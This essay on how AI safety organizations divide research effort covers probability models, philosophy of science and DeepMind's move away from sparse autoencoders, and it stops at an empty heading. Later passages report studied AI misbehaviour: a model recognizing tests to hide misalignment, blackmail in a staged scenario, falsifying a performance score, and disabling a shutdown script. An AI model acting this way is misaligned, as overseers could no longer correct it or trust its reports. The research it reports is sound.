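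AISI's special access to models is also less secure than the case for state research suggests. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI wrote that Anthropic had told it no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain had secured access to the latest generation of models and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If access failed again, much of the testing programme would suffer, but the grants and theoretical work could continue. AISI's alignment research therefore also protects it against losing the access that justified much of its original programme.

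Secrecy makes government institutes' research programmes harder for outsiders to judge. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because they are sensitive. This is clearly sensible for some work, since a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon might help somebody make one. AISI does publish some sensitive findings. In 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations, and in October it published two studies of biological AI tools.

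The institute's published agenda doesn't break down staff or money by domain. Publishing those figures would reveal much less than publishing its methods. If the institute released them every year, Parliament could check whether a change of name or minister had led it to move researchers between domains, and ask for the evidence behind the move. A committee with security clearance could examine the unpublished details in private.

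## When spreading effort raises the chance of success

If an organization published how many people work on each agenda, outsiders could follow its programme, but they couldn't tell whether the division was good. The following probability example, which uses invented numbers, shows what a good division depends on.

### Twelve researchers and two agendas

The director with twelve researchers wants at least one success, and can put all twelve on one agenda or six on each of two. An agenda is *workable* if its basic idea is right. In this example, n people on a workable agenda succeed in the time available with probability 1 − e^(−n/12), where e is about 2.718, and nobody can succeed on an unworkable one.

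| Assumption | Twelve people on one agenda | Six people on each of two |
|---|---|---|
| Both agendas are sure to be workable | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Each is workable with probability 0.5, independently | 31.6% | 35.5% |
| With probability 0.5 both are workable, otherwise neither is | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| As in the second row, but the first four people on any agenda produce nothing | 24.3% | 14.8% |

In the first row, each added researcher multiplies the chance of failure by about 0.92, whichever agenda she joins. Twelve people on one agenda fail with probability exp(−1), or 37 percent. If they split into two teams of six on separate agendas, each team fails with probability 61 percent, and both fail with probability 0.61 × 0.61, which is also 37 percent. Splitting the group therefore doesn't change the chance that at least one agenda succeeds.

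If each agenda has only a 50 percent chance of being workable, the two plans are no longer tied, and splitting the staff is better. A director who backs one agenda succeeds with probability 0.5 × 63.2, or 31.6 percent. If she splits her staff between two, she succeeds in 63.2 percent of the cases where both are workable, which happens a quarter of the time. Half the time only one is workable, and the six people working on it succeed with probability 39.3 percent. Her total chance is 0.25 × 63.2 + 0.5 × 39.3, or 35.5 percent. The gain comes entirely from the cases with one workable agenda, because a director who backed a single agenda would have picked the wrong one in half of them.

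The third row removes those cases. If both agendas depend on the same assumption, either both are workable or neither is, and the second agenda gives no protection. At the opposite extreme, exactly one of the two would always be workable, and splitting would succeed 39.3 percent of the time. Splitting adds between 0 and 7.7 percentage points, depending on how likely the two agendas are to be both workable or both unworkable.

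In the last row, four people on each agenda spend all their time on set-up work such as test software. A single team of twelve therefore has eight people left to do research. They have a 48.7 percent chance of success if the agenda is workable, and half that, 24.3 percent, after allowing for doubt about the agenda. Two teams of six have only two people each left to do research. Each team has a 7.7 percent chance of success after the same allowance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.077)², or 14.8 percent. Splitting lowers the chance of success here because the director has to use eight of her twelve researchers on set-up work instead of four.

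Splitting stops being better once each agenda loses only about 1.4 people to fixed overhead. A given overhead matters less to a larger organization, however. With 24 researchers and four lost on each agenda, splitting gives a 42.7 percent chance of success, compared with 40.6 percent for concentrating.

The choice also depends on how quickly an agenda's chance of success rises as researchers are added. If three people could do what took twelve in the first table, and there were no fixed cost, the chance of success would be 49 percent with one agenda and 68 percent with two. The seventh to twelfth researchers would add very little to the first agenda, so they would be much more useful on the second.

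### Why investment theory fits poorly

Anthropic and Krakovna both used the word "portfolio", which comes from finance. Standard portfolio theory helps an investor balance average return against variance, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. The investor's returns add together, so a £100 gain on one share cancels a £100 loss on another. Mixing shares that don't rise and fall together can therefore give a steadier total for the same average.

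A director who needs one working safety method cares about the chance of getting it, rather than the sum of partial returns. Suppose one project is certain to deliver 30 percent of a method, and another has a 30 percent chance of delivering all of it. The averages are equal, so an investor who dislikes variance would choose the first. But if 30 percent of a method protects nobody, the director should choose the second.

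Lower correlation between agendas also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If two agendas each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 20 percent when they succeed or fail together and 36 percent when they are independent. The average number of successes is 0.4 in both cases. Lower correlation therefore helps the director by making it more likely that she gets the one success she wants, whereas it helps the investor by making the same average return more predictable.

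Investors also have years of price data for estimating correlations, and they can put 3 percent of their money into one stock. An organization with twelve researchers can't divide its staff as easily, because 3 percent of twelve is about a third of a person.

Investment theory fits better when the projects' benefits add up, for example if each project would remove a small, separate part of the risk from AI. Even then, it is unclear why a director should accept a smaller average reduction in risk to make the reduction more predictable.

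### When every part has to work

An organization sometimes needs more than one of its agendas to succeed. Google DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment, and either one may be enough if the other fails. But its work on misuse and its work on misalignment both need to succeed, because either problem could cause severe harm by itself.

Krakovna gives an example of the first kind. Designers could explicitly tell a system to keep air breathable and also have it learn a more abstract idea of harm that includes air pollution. If the system learned the abstract idea badly, the explicit instruction might still protect the air.

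For the second kind, suppose the director needs two defences, both certain to be workable, and the formula from the first table applies to each. She has to divide her staff, because if all twelve people work on one defence, the other never gets built and she has no chance of success. Putting six on each gives her a 0.393 × 0.393, or 15.5 percent, chance, and a nine-three split gives her 11.7 percent. Her chances are much worse than when one success was enough.

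Shared assumptions now raise the chance of success instead of lowering it. If each defence is workable with probability 0.5, independently, the chance that both succeed is 3.9 percent. If either both are workable or neither is, the chance is 7.7 percent. A director whose plan needs every part to work does better if the parts depend on one assumption than on several equally doubtful ones. She would want a backup plan to depend on different assumptions from the main plan.

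A minimum team size lowers the chance of success even more here. If the first four people on each defence produce nothing, twelve people split evenly succeed only 2.4 percent of the time, even when both defences are certain to be workable. Doubling the staff to 24 raises the figure to 23.7 percent. A small organization should probably build one defence and look for a partner that is already building the other.

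### How a field can divide itself

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) how a scientific community should divide its researchers. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, who can either study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everybody agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them. Each chemist's choice is reasonable, but the group is still searching because nobody has tried guesswork, the only method that could have found the structure.

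In Kitcher's first model, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − exp(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. The second row of the first table is close to this, with p = 0.5 and k = 1/12, but to keep the algebra simple Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. If there are N researchers in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

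n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At that point, one more researcher would add about as much to either method. If the formula gives more than N, everybody should use the better method.

If two agendas have p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, and k is still 1/12, the director should put nine of her twelve researchers on the first and three on the second. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2, all twelve should join the first. With the original probabilities, a field of 120 researchers should divide 63 to 57. A large field should therefore split almost evenly between agendas that a small organization should staff much less evenly.

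Kitcher also modelled methods that need a critical mass, where the chance of success rises slowly at first as researchers join, then quickly, then levels off. If a full team is less than half the workforce, the field should fully staff both methods. If a full team would take everybody, they should all join the better method. Between these cases, splitting can still be right when the methods are about equally promising. For example, with twelve researchers and a full team of nine, two teams of six would each have 74 percent of a full team's chance.

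Kitcher then replaced the high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want only the prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everybody using it has an equal chance of winning. As one method gets crowded, each person's chance falls, and some leave for the method they consider less promising. In the field of 120, they would stop switching with about 75 on the better method and 45 on the other. The field would then succeed with probability 79.2 percent, close to the 79.5 percent for the best possible split and well above the 50 percent if everybody chose the better method.

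Selfish researchers do worse when a method needs a critical mass. If everybody in a large field uses the first method, nobody gains by switching alone, since one person cannot get the second method started. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole team to the second method. This is a good argument for having organizations with some central control, because a director with twelve people can start an agenda that no researcher would sensibly pursue alone.

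Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, developed the idea that rewards can divide a field well. He argued that the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, is especially good at allocating researchers where successes after the first bring society little extra benefit. That condition fits the chemists, since nobody needs the same structure twice, but it fits AI safety less well. A second working method could protect people when the first one fails, and where several defences must all work, the last success is as valuable as the first.

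Strevens was also less optimistic later. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examined ways the priority rule might fail to move people out of fashionable, overcrowded ideas. Safety researchers have an additional reason to stay on a crowded agenda if a funder prefers it, because they may lose their salaries as well as their share of the credit by leaving.

Muldoon and Weisberg argue in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that both philosophers' results no longer hold when the models' assumptions change modestly. Kitcher's model, for example, assumes that prize-seekers know how many people are using each method and how likely it is to succeed. Kitcher defended this as an idealization of the rough judgements that scientists already make, but it is a large idealization in AI safety, where outsiders' estimates of an agenda's staff can range from 5 to 50.

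Another assumption is that everybody can recognize a correct answer. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the case for the priority rule depends on findings that other scientists can reproduce, and that the rule discourages them from checking. In AI safety, a method might appear to work until it fails on a more capable model. Each new agenda then brings another chance of a false success. If an unworkable agenda had a 10 percent chance of looking successful, a director would be fooled 5 percent of the time with one agenda from the second row of the first table, and nearly 10 percent of the time with two.

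Kitcher's model of rival theories takes some account of the harm from being wrong. Suppose one theory is true with probability q₁ and its rival with probability q₂. If everybody works on the true one, the community gains u₁, and if everybody works on the false one, it loses u₁. By dividing its workers, the community settles the dispute with probability p and gains a smaller amount, u₂. When both theories can have full teams, dividing is better if

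p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

With odds of 60 to 40 and p = 0.5, dividing effort is better if settling the dispute is worth more than 40 percent of what the community would gain by backing the true theory from the start. A strong lead for one theory, or an urgent need for results, would favour choosing a single theory.

### When researchers agree too early

In Kitcher's model, researchers choose a division once. In practice, they see each other's results and reconsider, which can undo a good division. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers, whose confidence that a new treatment is better than the old one is 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two above 50 percent try the new treatment, while the others keep using the old one, which everybody understands well.

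The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both trials go slightly against it. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better. When all four hear both results, their confidence that the treatment is better falls to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. Nobody is now above 50 percent, so nobody tries the treatment again, and they get no new evidence that could correct the mistake. With these numbers, two misleading results occur 16 percent of the time.

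If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been at about 56 percent and would have run another trial. She would also have kept testing the treatment if she had been more stubborn. With a starting confidence of 80 percent, she would still have been at 64 percent after hearing both results. This is a point in favour of founders like Bengio, whose confidence in an idea can keep work on it going through early disappointments.

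Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In some groups everyone saw all the results, and in others people sat in a circle and saw only their two neighbours' results. The circle found the better treatment more often. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people, and those with fewer connections were generally more reliable. In sparser networks, a run of bad results discouraged only a few neighbours, so somebody was usually still trying the new treatment when better results came.

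The less connected groups took much longer to reach the right answer. They were also slower when the old treatment was the better one, and in that case limited communication didn't improve their accuracy, because every group eventually reached the right answer. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that keep several approaches alive can also delay agreement on a successful one. A field of secretive and stubborn researchers might never agree.

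Philosophers usually illustrate Zollman's result with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method could not reliably detect the kind that causes ulcers. In the usual account, his study persuaded researchers to drop the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and about thirty years passed before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed it was right.

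The usual account is probably wrong, because most researchers seem to have abandoned the theory before Palmer published. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four of the 162 papers they analysed mention bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contain the word "acid" or a related term. The search missed work in other languages, but this evidence is still better than any previously offered for Palmer's influence.

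Radomski and his co-authors could not think of another historical case that clearly fits. They also point out that when more people see a mistaken result, more can notice the mistake. They still consider models like Zollman's useful for exploring what might happen. For a safety organization, the model is a reason to let one team continue after a rival group's bad result, but not a strong enough reason to hide results from colleagues.

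### Inside each organization or across the field

A field can cover several agendas even if each organization works on only one. The next table extends the first example to two organizations of twelve people each. Each agenda has a 50 percent chance of being workable, independent of the others unless otherwise noted in the table, and every team loses four people to set-up work.

| What the two organizations do | Chance of at least one success |
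|---|---|
| Each works on a different agenda | 42.7% |
| Each works on a different agenda, but the two are workable or unworkable together | 36.8% |
| Both work on the same agenda, in separate teams | 36.8% |
| Each splits its staff between the same two agendas | 26.3% |

The field does best here when each organization concentrates on one agenda and the two choose different ones. If each organization instead splits its researchers between two agendas, there are four teams rather than two, and 16 of the 24 researchers are doing set-up work. Giving each of the four teams a different agenda would raise the chance of success only slightly, to 27.3 percent.

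Variety across the field also protects against shared beliefs better than variety within one organization. A director who hires like-minded people may run two agendas that both rest on an assumption none of them doubts. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists accepted calculations that no force could move the continents. Kitcher notes that Alexander du Toit and a few others still kept developing continental drift theory. A twelve-person institute whose director believed the calculations might not have kept du Toit on for long.

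An organization still has good reasons to run more than one agenda. If one fails, its staff can move to another. The director also doesn't need to guess what other groups will do. Where several defences must all work, making sure they fit together is easier under common leadership. These advantages grow with size, since an organization of fifty people can set up several teams.

In these calculations, a group of twelve does better with one main agenda that few others are pursuing, unless small teams can do useful work on it. This helps the field only if organizations choose different agendas. The second and third rows of the table have the same figure because two agendas that share a fatal assumption give no more protection than two teams on one agenda.

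Organizations that share a funder are less likely to pursue different research agendas. A funder that ranks proposals by promise and funds them from the top may pay several groups for the same kind of work, even though each grant looks reasonable by itself. A second funder that trusts the same advisers will probably make similar choices. The field then has much less variety than one would expect from the number of organizations. Coefficient Giving funds enough safety groups that its beliefs could affect many of them, but that doesn't show that its grants are too similar.

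A large funder can also divide money across the field according to Kitcher's formula, which no single organization can do. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science help determine how researchers divide among methods, so the field need not rely on individual ambition. A funder supporting 120 researchers could aim for something like the 63–57 split, deliberately funding the less promising agenda as well.

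Krakovna is interested in the suggestion that grantmakers reject weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. The lottery would stop the judges' shared taste from deciding which of the good proposals receive money. It would not help an unusual proposal that the judges had already rejected as weak, so they would have to be lenient in the first round.

Beliefs can spread between organizations without a funder's involvement, because researchers change jobs, read the same papers and talk to each other. Resolution's founders complained that exchange between organizations is slow. In Zollman's model, this slowness would be partly useful, because one group's bad year would not immediately discourage the others. It would also slow the spread of good results, which matters more if there is little time left.

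### What the director would have to estimate

To use any of these calculations, the director needs to estimate the chance that each agenda is workable. Nobody has a good record to base this on, because most agendas are only a few years old and few have clearly succeeded or failed. The people who know an agenda best usually work on it and tend to be optimistic about it. She could ask several outsiders for estimates, but if they all learned about the agenda from the same papers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had drawn on different sources.

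She also needs the chance that the second agenda is workable if the first one is. Suppose each agenda loses one person to set-up work and has a 50 percent chance of being workable. Splitting twelve people between them is then better only if the conditional chance is below about 70 percent. She cannot calculate that chance from past results, as an investor could from share prices, but she can ask the leads of both projects to list the assumptions their work depends on and compare the lists. This comparison will miss any assumption that neither lead thought of.

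The benefit of each extra researcher is hard to measure because organizations rarely run the same agenda with teams of different sizes. When they do, the larger team may also have better staff or more compute.

If thirty people at other organizations are working on a director's favourite agenda, her own team of twelve may add more to the second-best one. She would do better to call the other directors than to rely on published staff estimates. She also has to decide whether one successful agenda would be enough, which depends on what her organization is trying to prevent and what others have already built.

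Some of these errors lower the chance of success more than others. In the first table, a director who splits her staff between agendas that turn out to share an assumption has a 31.6 percent chance of success, the same as if she had chosen one. If she splits them without realizing that four people on each agenda will produce nothing, her chance is 14.8 percent instead of 24.3. She should therefore probably find out the smallest useful team size first. She may be able to learn it fairly quickly by giving a team of three a few months and seeing how much of that time goes to maintenance.

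## When disappointing results justify moving people: the case of sparse autoencoders

A director's first estimate of whether an agenda is workable will often be wrong, so she needs a way to revise it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team revised its estimate in March 2025, when it moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team published the experiment, its reasons and some of its internal disagreements, so outsiders can judge how well the evidence supported the move.

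### Why the team invested in SAEs

A language model represents its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and a single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts each list into a few active features, then approximates the original list from them. Training penalizes it for approximating the list badly and for using too many features. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one concept, which they can identify by reading the texts that activate it.

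An accurate and complete set of features would have made most other interpretability work easier. Researchers could have seen which concepts a model was using, including ones they hadn't thought to look for. The most ambitious hope was to list everything a model could represent and check the list for anything dangerous.

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. It mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activity from a given number of active features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be before it was useful. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

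Researchers also measured how understandable the features were by having a language model guess what each one represented, then scoring how well the guess predicted the feature's activity on other text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that an SAE would still get an excellent average score if nearly all its features recognized particular word pairs and a few incomprehensible ones did all the reconstruction of the model's activations.

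### The harmful-intent test

The team wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and that should favor SAEs. It chose detecting harmful intent, which means recognizing when a user is asking a model for help causing harm. Smith and his co-authors ran the test on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion parameters.

The team compared two kinds of classifier. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. A sparse probe does the same with only a few SAE features. The team expected the linear probe to do better on prompts like its training examples, but thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation, while a probe restricted to a few features for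 ideas like danger or violence should have less opportunity to.

The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other sources. The team added jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The out-of-distribution examples used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as finding synonyms.

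The team scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set, where it would put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order.

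Sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred worse to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Probes that used a single feature did worse than the linear probe, and those with five or more came close but generally didn't match it.

The team then checked whether its SAEs had caused the poor results. They came from Gemma Scope, a collection it had released in 2024, and had not been trained on the model's chat responses. Further training on chats improved the sparse probes, but they still didn't match the linear probe. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructions of the model's activity. On the out-of-distribution set, this probe scored about 0.05 lower than the original linear probe with the original SAEs and 0.04 lower with the retrained ones, so the SAEs were losing information that mattered for the task.

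SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its data. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to detect question marks, and the researchers realized that only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing this and similar differences before the final comparison probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison may therefore understate how useful SAEs were, although a parallel study by Kantamneni and colleagues found such mistakes with simpler methods.

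### The decision

Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and they also considered negative results from other groups. Kantamneni and colleagues had tested sparse probes on many datasets and found that they rarely beat ordinary ones. Others had reported poor results from using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAEs did.

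Anthropic researchers, by contrast, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, which came from combining information across the whole prompt. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments this kind of advantage shrank when the ordinary probes could also combine information across a prompt. The survey cautions that this difference may not explain all the disagreement between studies, since they also used different features and classifiers.

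SAEs also had known defects. Their features left out some concepts. A feature could combine two ideas, or fail to respond to clear examples of its concept because a more specific feature responded to them instead. Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, and Smith and his co-authors doubted that such a list existed.

Finally, the team considered how few useful applications anyone had found. Most clear successes involved rather artificial tasks or simple concepts, such as recognizing a text-search pattern. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, people should have had less trouble finding tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. Nanda later said that his team disagreed about how much the harmful-intent test should count, and that all the evidence together had changed his own mind.

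The team made different decisions about different parts of its work:

| Work | Decision in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Improving how accurately SAEs rebuild activity | Largely stopped |
| Using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour or faulty data | Kept as one tool among others |
| Fixing the basic defects of SAEs | Encouraged outside the team, which might return if others made progress |
| Comparing models before and after further training | New priority |
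| Studying models deliberately trained to deceive | New priority |
| Interpreting models that reason before answering | New priority |

Most of the new work was still interpretability, so the researchers could use much of what they already knew. Google DeepMind also recruited for a new Applied Interpretability subteam, which would use models' internal activity to make deployed models safer. Arthur Conmy, one of the post's main authors, has since made a bigger change and now works on the later stages of Gemini's training.

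### How much four failures should change a belief

A director can use Bayes' rule to check whether several weak results justify such a large change. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that SAEs will transform interpretability. Even a transformative method will fail some tests because it doesn't suit the task. She estimates that a given test fails with probability 0.6 if SAEs are transformative and 0.9 if they aren't. Each failure multiplies the odds that they are transformative by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. Her belief falls to 40 percent after one failure, 31 after two, 23 after three and 16 after four.

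This calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 40 percent chance that the available SAEs are badly trained, whatever the method's potential, and that badly trained SAEs fail every test. To keep the overall failure rates at 0.6 and 0.9, well-trained SAEs must fail one test in three if the method is transformative and five in six if it isn't. The chance of four failures is then

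0.4 + 0.6 × (1/3)⁴ = 0.407 if SAEs are transformative, and

0.4 + 0.6 × (5/6)⁴ = 0.689 if they are not.

After four failures, her belief falls only to 37 percent, hardly lower than after one. A fifth failure would raise it to 39 percent, because bad training would become a more likely explanation for all five. But if she confirmed that the SAEs were well trained, the same four failures would reduce her belief to 2.5 percent. She may therefore learn more by checking for a shared cause than by running another test.

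Some of the evidence against SAEs may have had shared causes. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on the same model and collection of SAEs as the DeepMind team, although they repeated the work with another model and another type of SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also raises the possibility that a few extremely large values in a model's activations interfere with SAEs in general. The DeepMind team had ruled out the lack of chat data as a shared cause, but admitted that it was very hard to tell fundamental defects from fixable ones.

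A director who treated all these failures as independent would therefore be too confident. The defects that researchers found by examining the features are a separate kind of evidence because they don't depend on whether a particular task suited SAEs, though they might still come from the same bad training.

### Whether the test was about SAEs

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the harmful-intent test was weak evidence about SAEs in particular. He wrote that even if an SAE divided a model's activity perfectly into understandable concepts, a sparse probe might not generalize much better than a linear one. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that is a problem for interpretability in general.

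Marks's objection changes the numbers in the Bayesian example. If even a transformative method would fail such tests 85 percent of the time, and a method that isn't transformative would fail them 90 percent of the time, four independent failures would lower the director's belief from 50 percent to only 44 percent.

Marks said that when a simple method that requires no understanding of a model beats an SAE, people should usually conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they thought. He counted a linear probe as such a method when people use it only as a classifier. A director who agreed with him would have less reason to move researchers from SAEs to another interpretability technique, and more reason to ask whether they should work on interpretability at all.

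Nanda replied that SAEs ought to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. If linear probes work and SAEs don't, he counts that against SAEs. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Either they were poor SAEs or harmful intent was not a true concept in the model.

Smith and colleagues partly conceded Marks's point, since they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Nanda's reply is stronger about the information that SAEs lost. The linear probe did worse on activations reconstructed by the SAEs than on the original ones, which is a flaw in the SAEs rather than in interpretability in general.

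Marks preferred tests in which people examine the features and remove the ones a classifier should ignore. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender features without needing examples that separated gender from profession. He thought most of interpretability's value lay in cases like this, where nobody has the data to isolate an unwanted influence, and attributed only about 35 percent of it to discovering unexpected problems. But researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases. Another commenter doubted the problem would arise often, since a developer could put the same effort into collecting the missing data.

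### The pragmatic programme

By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models completely. That December, his team at Google DeepMind set out a new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper recommends that researchers start with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a "proxy task" they can measure on today's models. It also recommends trying simple methods first and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

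The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, apparently because it recognized the tests. When Anthropic's researchers used the difference in internal activity between two prompts to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple method, even though the DeepMind team would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

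In exploratory work, the team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and drops it if there are no signs of progress. Under this approach, researchers who want to continue should set another fixed period and extend only once, ideally after talking to somebody outside the project. If the team had set such deadlines for SAEs in early 2024, it might have tested their usefulness months sooner.

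A strict deadline would also end some good projects. If a valuable idea has a 10 percent chance of showing progress in any two-week period, a team that allows two periods will keep it only 19 percent of the time. The team reduces this risk by allowing longer periods for slower kinds of research and letting people try a new approach to the same problem.

One commenter on the post thought this way of choosing projects would steer people away from important discoveries. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before working them out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that avoid it. Only research that beats those methods would survive, even if it explains little.

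The team agreed that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though its members disagreed about how much. It called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several", but expected such work to attract too many people because many researchers find it more enjoyable. The team admitted that it was hard to tell whether reverse engineering was overcrowded.

The pragmatic approach has had some practical results. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied. According to Shah and Farquhar, the team has also helped add probes to Gemini's protections against misuse, and has tested AI agents that report how a training method changes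 a model's behaviour. Several alignment projects at the company have used these agents.

The team didn't abandon SAEs. Later in December 2025, it announced Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a free collection of interpretability tools for every model in the Gemma 3 family. The collection includes SAEs and transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate part of a model's computation. Releasing it took effort that the team could have spent on its new priorities. But the release lets outsiders keep trying to fix the basic defects of SAEs, and the team can return to SAEs if they succeed.

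### Why Anthropic continued

Anthropic, which had called interpretability a risky bet in 2023, kept pursuing ambitious versions of it. In March 2025, at about the time of the DeepMind post, it published its research on circuit tracing. Its researchers used cross-layer transcoders, which represent a model's computation as sparse features that can affect several later layers. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how these features influenced each other and the answer, then removed the least important parts so that a person could read it. They found signs that a model plans ahead, for example by choosing a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it.

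A member of Nanda's team liked these papers partly because they allowed for some manual correction of the graphs. On that view, the features could help suggest explanations without being the model's true concepts. Marks already thought of SAEs in a similar way, as a sophisticated way to group similar activity, with some connection to a model's workings. He acknowledged that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account had more reason to change their minds.

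In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a different method, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in a model's activity would alter what the model goes on to say. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activity at that layer and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activity at the same or a later position t′. They average over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying the current activity by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to say, now or later.

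In one test, a model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" before the model answered, and when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the most active patterns of this kind left Claude fluent but reduced its success at multi-step reasoning to nearly zero. This suggests that the lens detects patterns the model uses to reason.

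Anthropic also used the lens to look for misbehaviour. In a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes attempted blackmail. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model falsified a performance score.

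These examples are promising for auditors, but they don't show how often the lens would find a problem that nobody had suspected. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as imperfect, partly because the basic version can only show concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary). The lens is not an SAE, so its success doesn't show that the DeepMind team was wrong to move away from SAEs, but it is better evidence against giving up on large questions about how models work.

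The two companies could respond differently to the same failures if they valued the alternatives differently. Suppose keeping a team on SAEs yields 10 units of safety benefit if SAEs are transformative and 1 unit if they are merely a useful tool, while other work yields 3. The team should stay if the chance that SAEs are transformative is above 22 percent. In the earlier example, a director who treated the four failures as independent put that chance at 16 percent and should move her people, while one who suspected a shared flaw put it at 37 percent and should keep them on SAEs. If the other work yielded 5 units, both should move their people.

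Access to models may also matter. According to Google DeepMind's team, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic is unusually good at exploratory research and finds measurable tasks most useful as a final check. The group once supervised a project that spent a month or two on the vague question of what an AI assistant's character is before finding something to measure. It was among the first to study the internals of each new frontier model, which made such exploration more likely to succeed. The DeepMind team thought this early access and the group's good judgement justified looser deadlines, but that most other researchers lacked these advantages.

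The companies differ less than their research slogans suggest. Anthropic also uses simple methods when they work, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. Researchers from both companies, including Nanda and Lindsey, wrote the review *The Circuits Research Landscape* together. Marks was giving his own opinion, so Anthropic's leaders may have continued for other reasons.

### What result would settle the dispute

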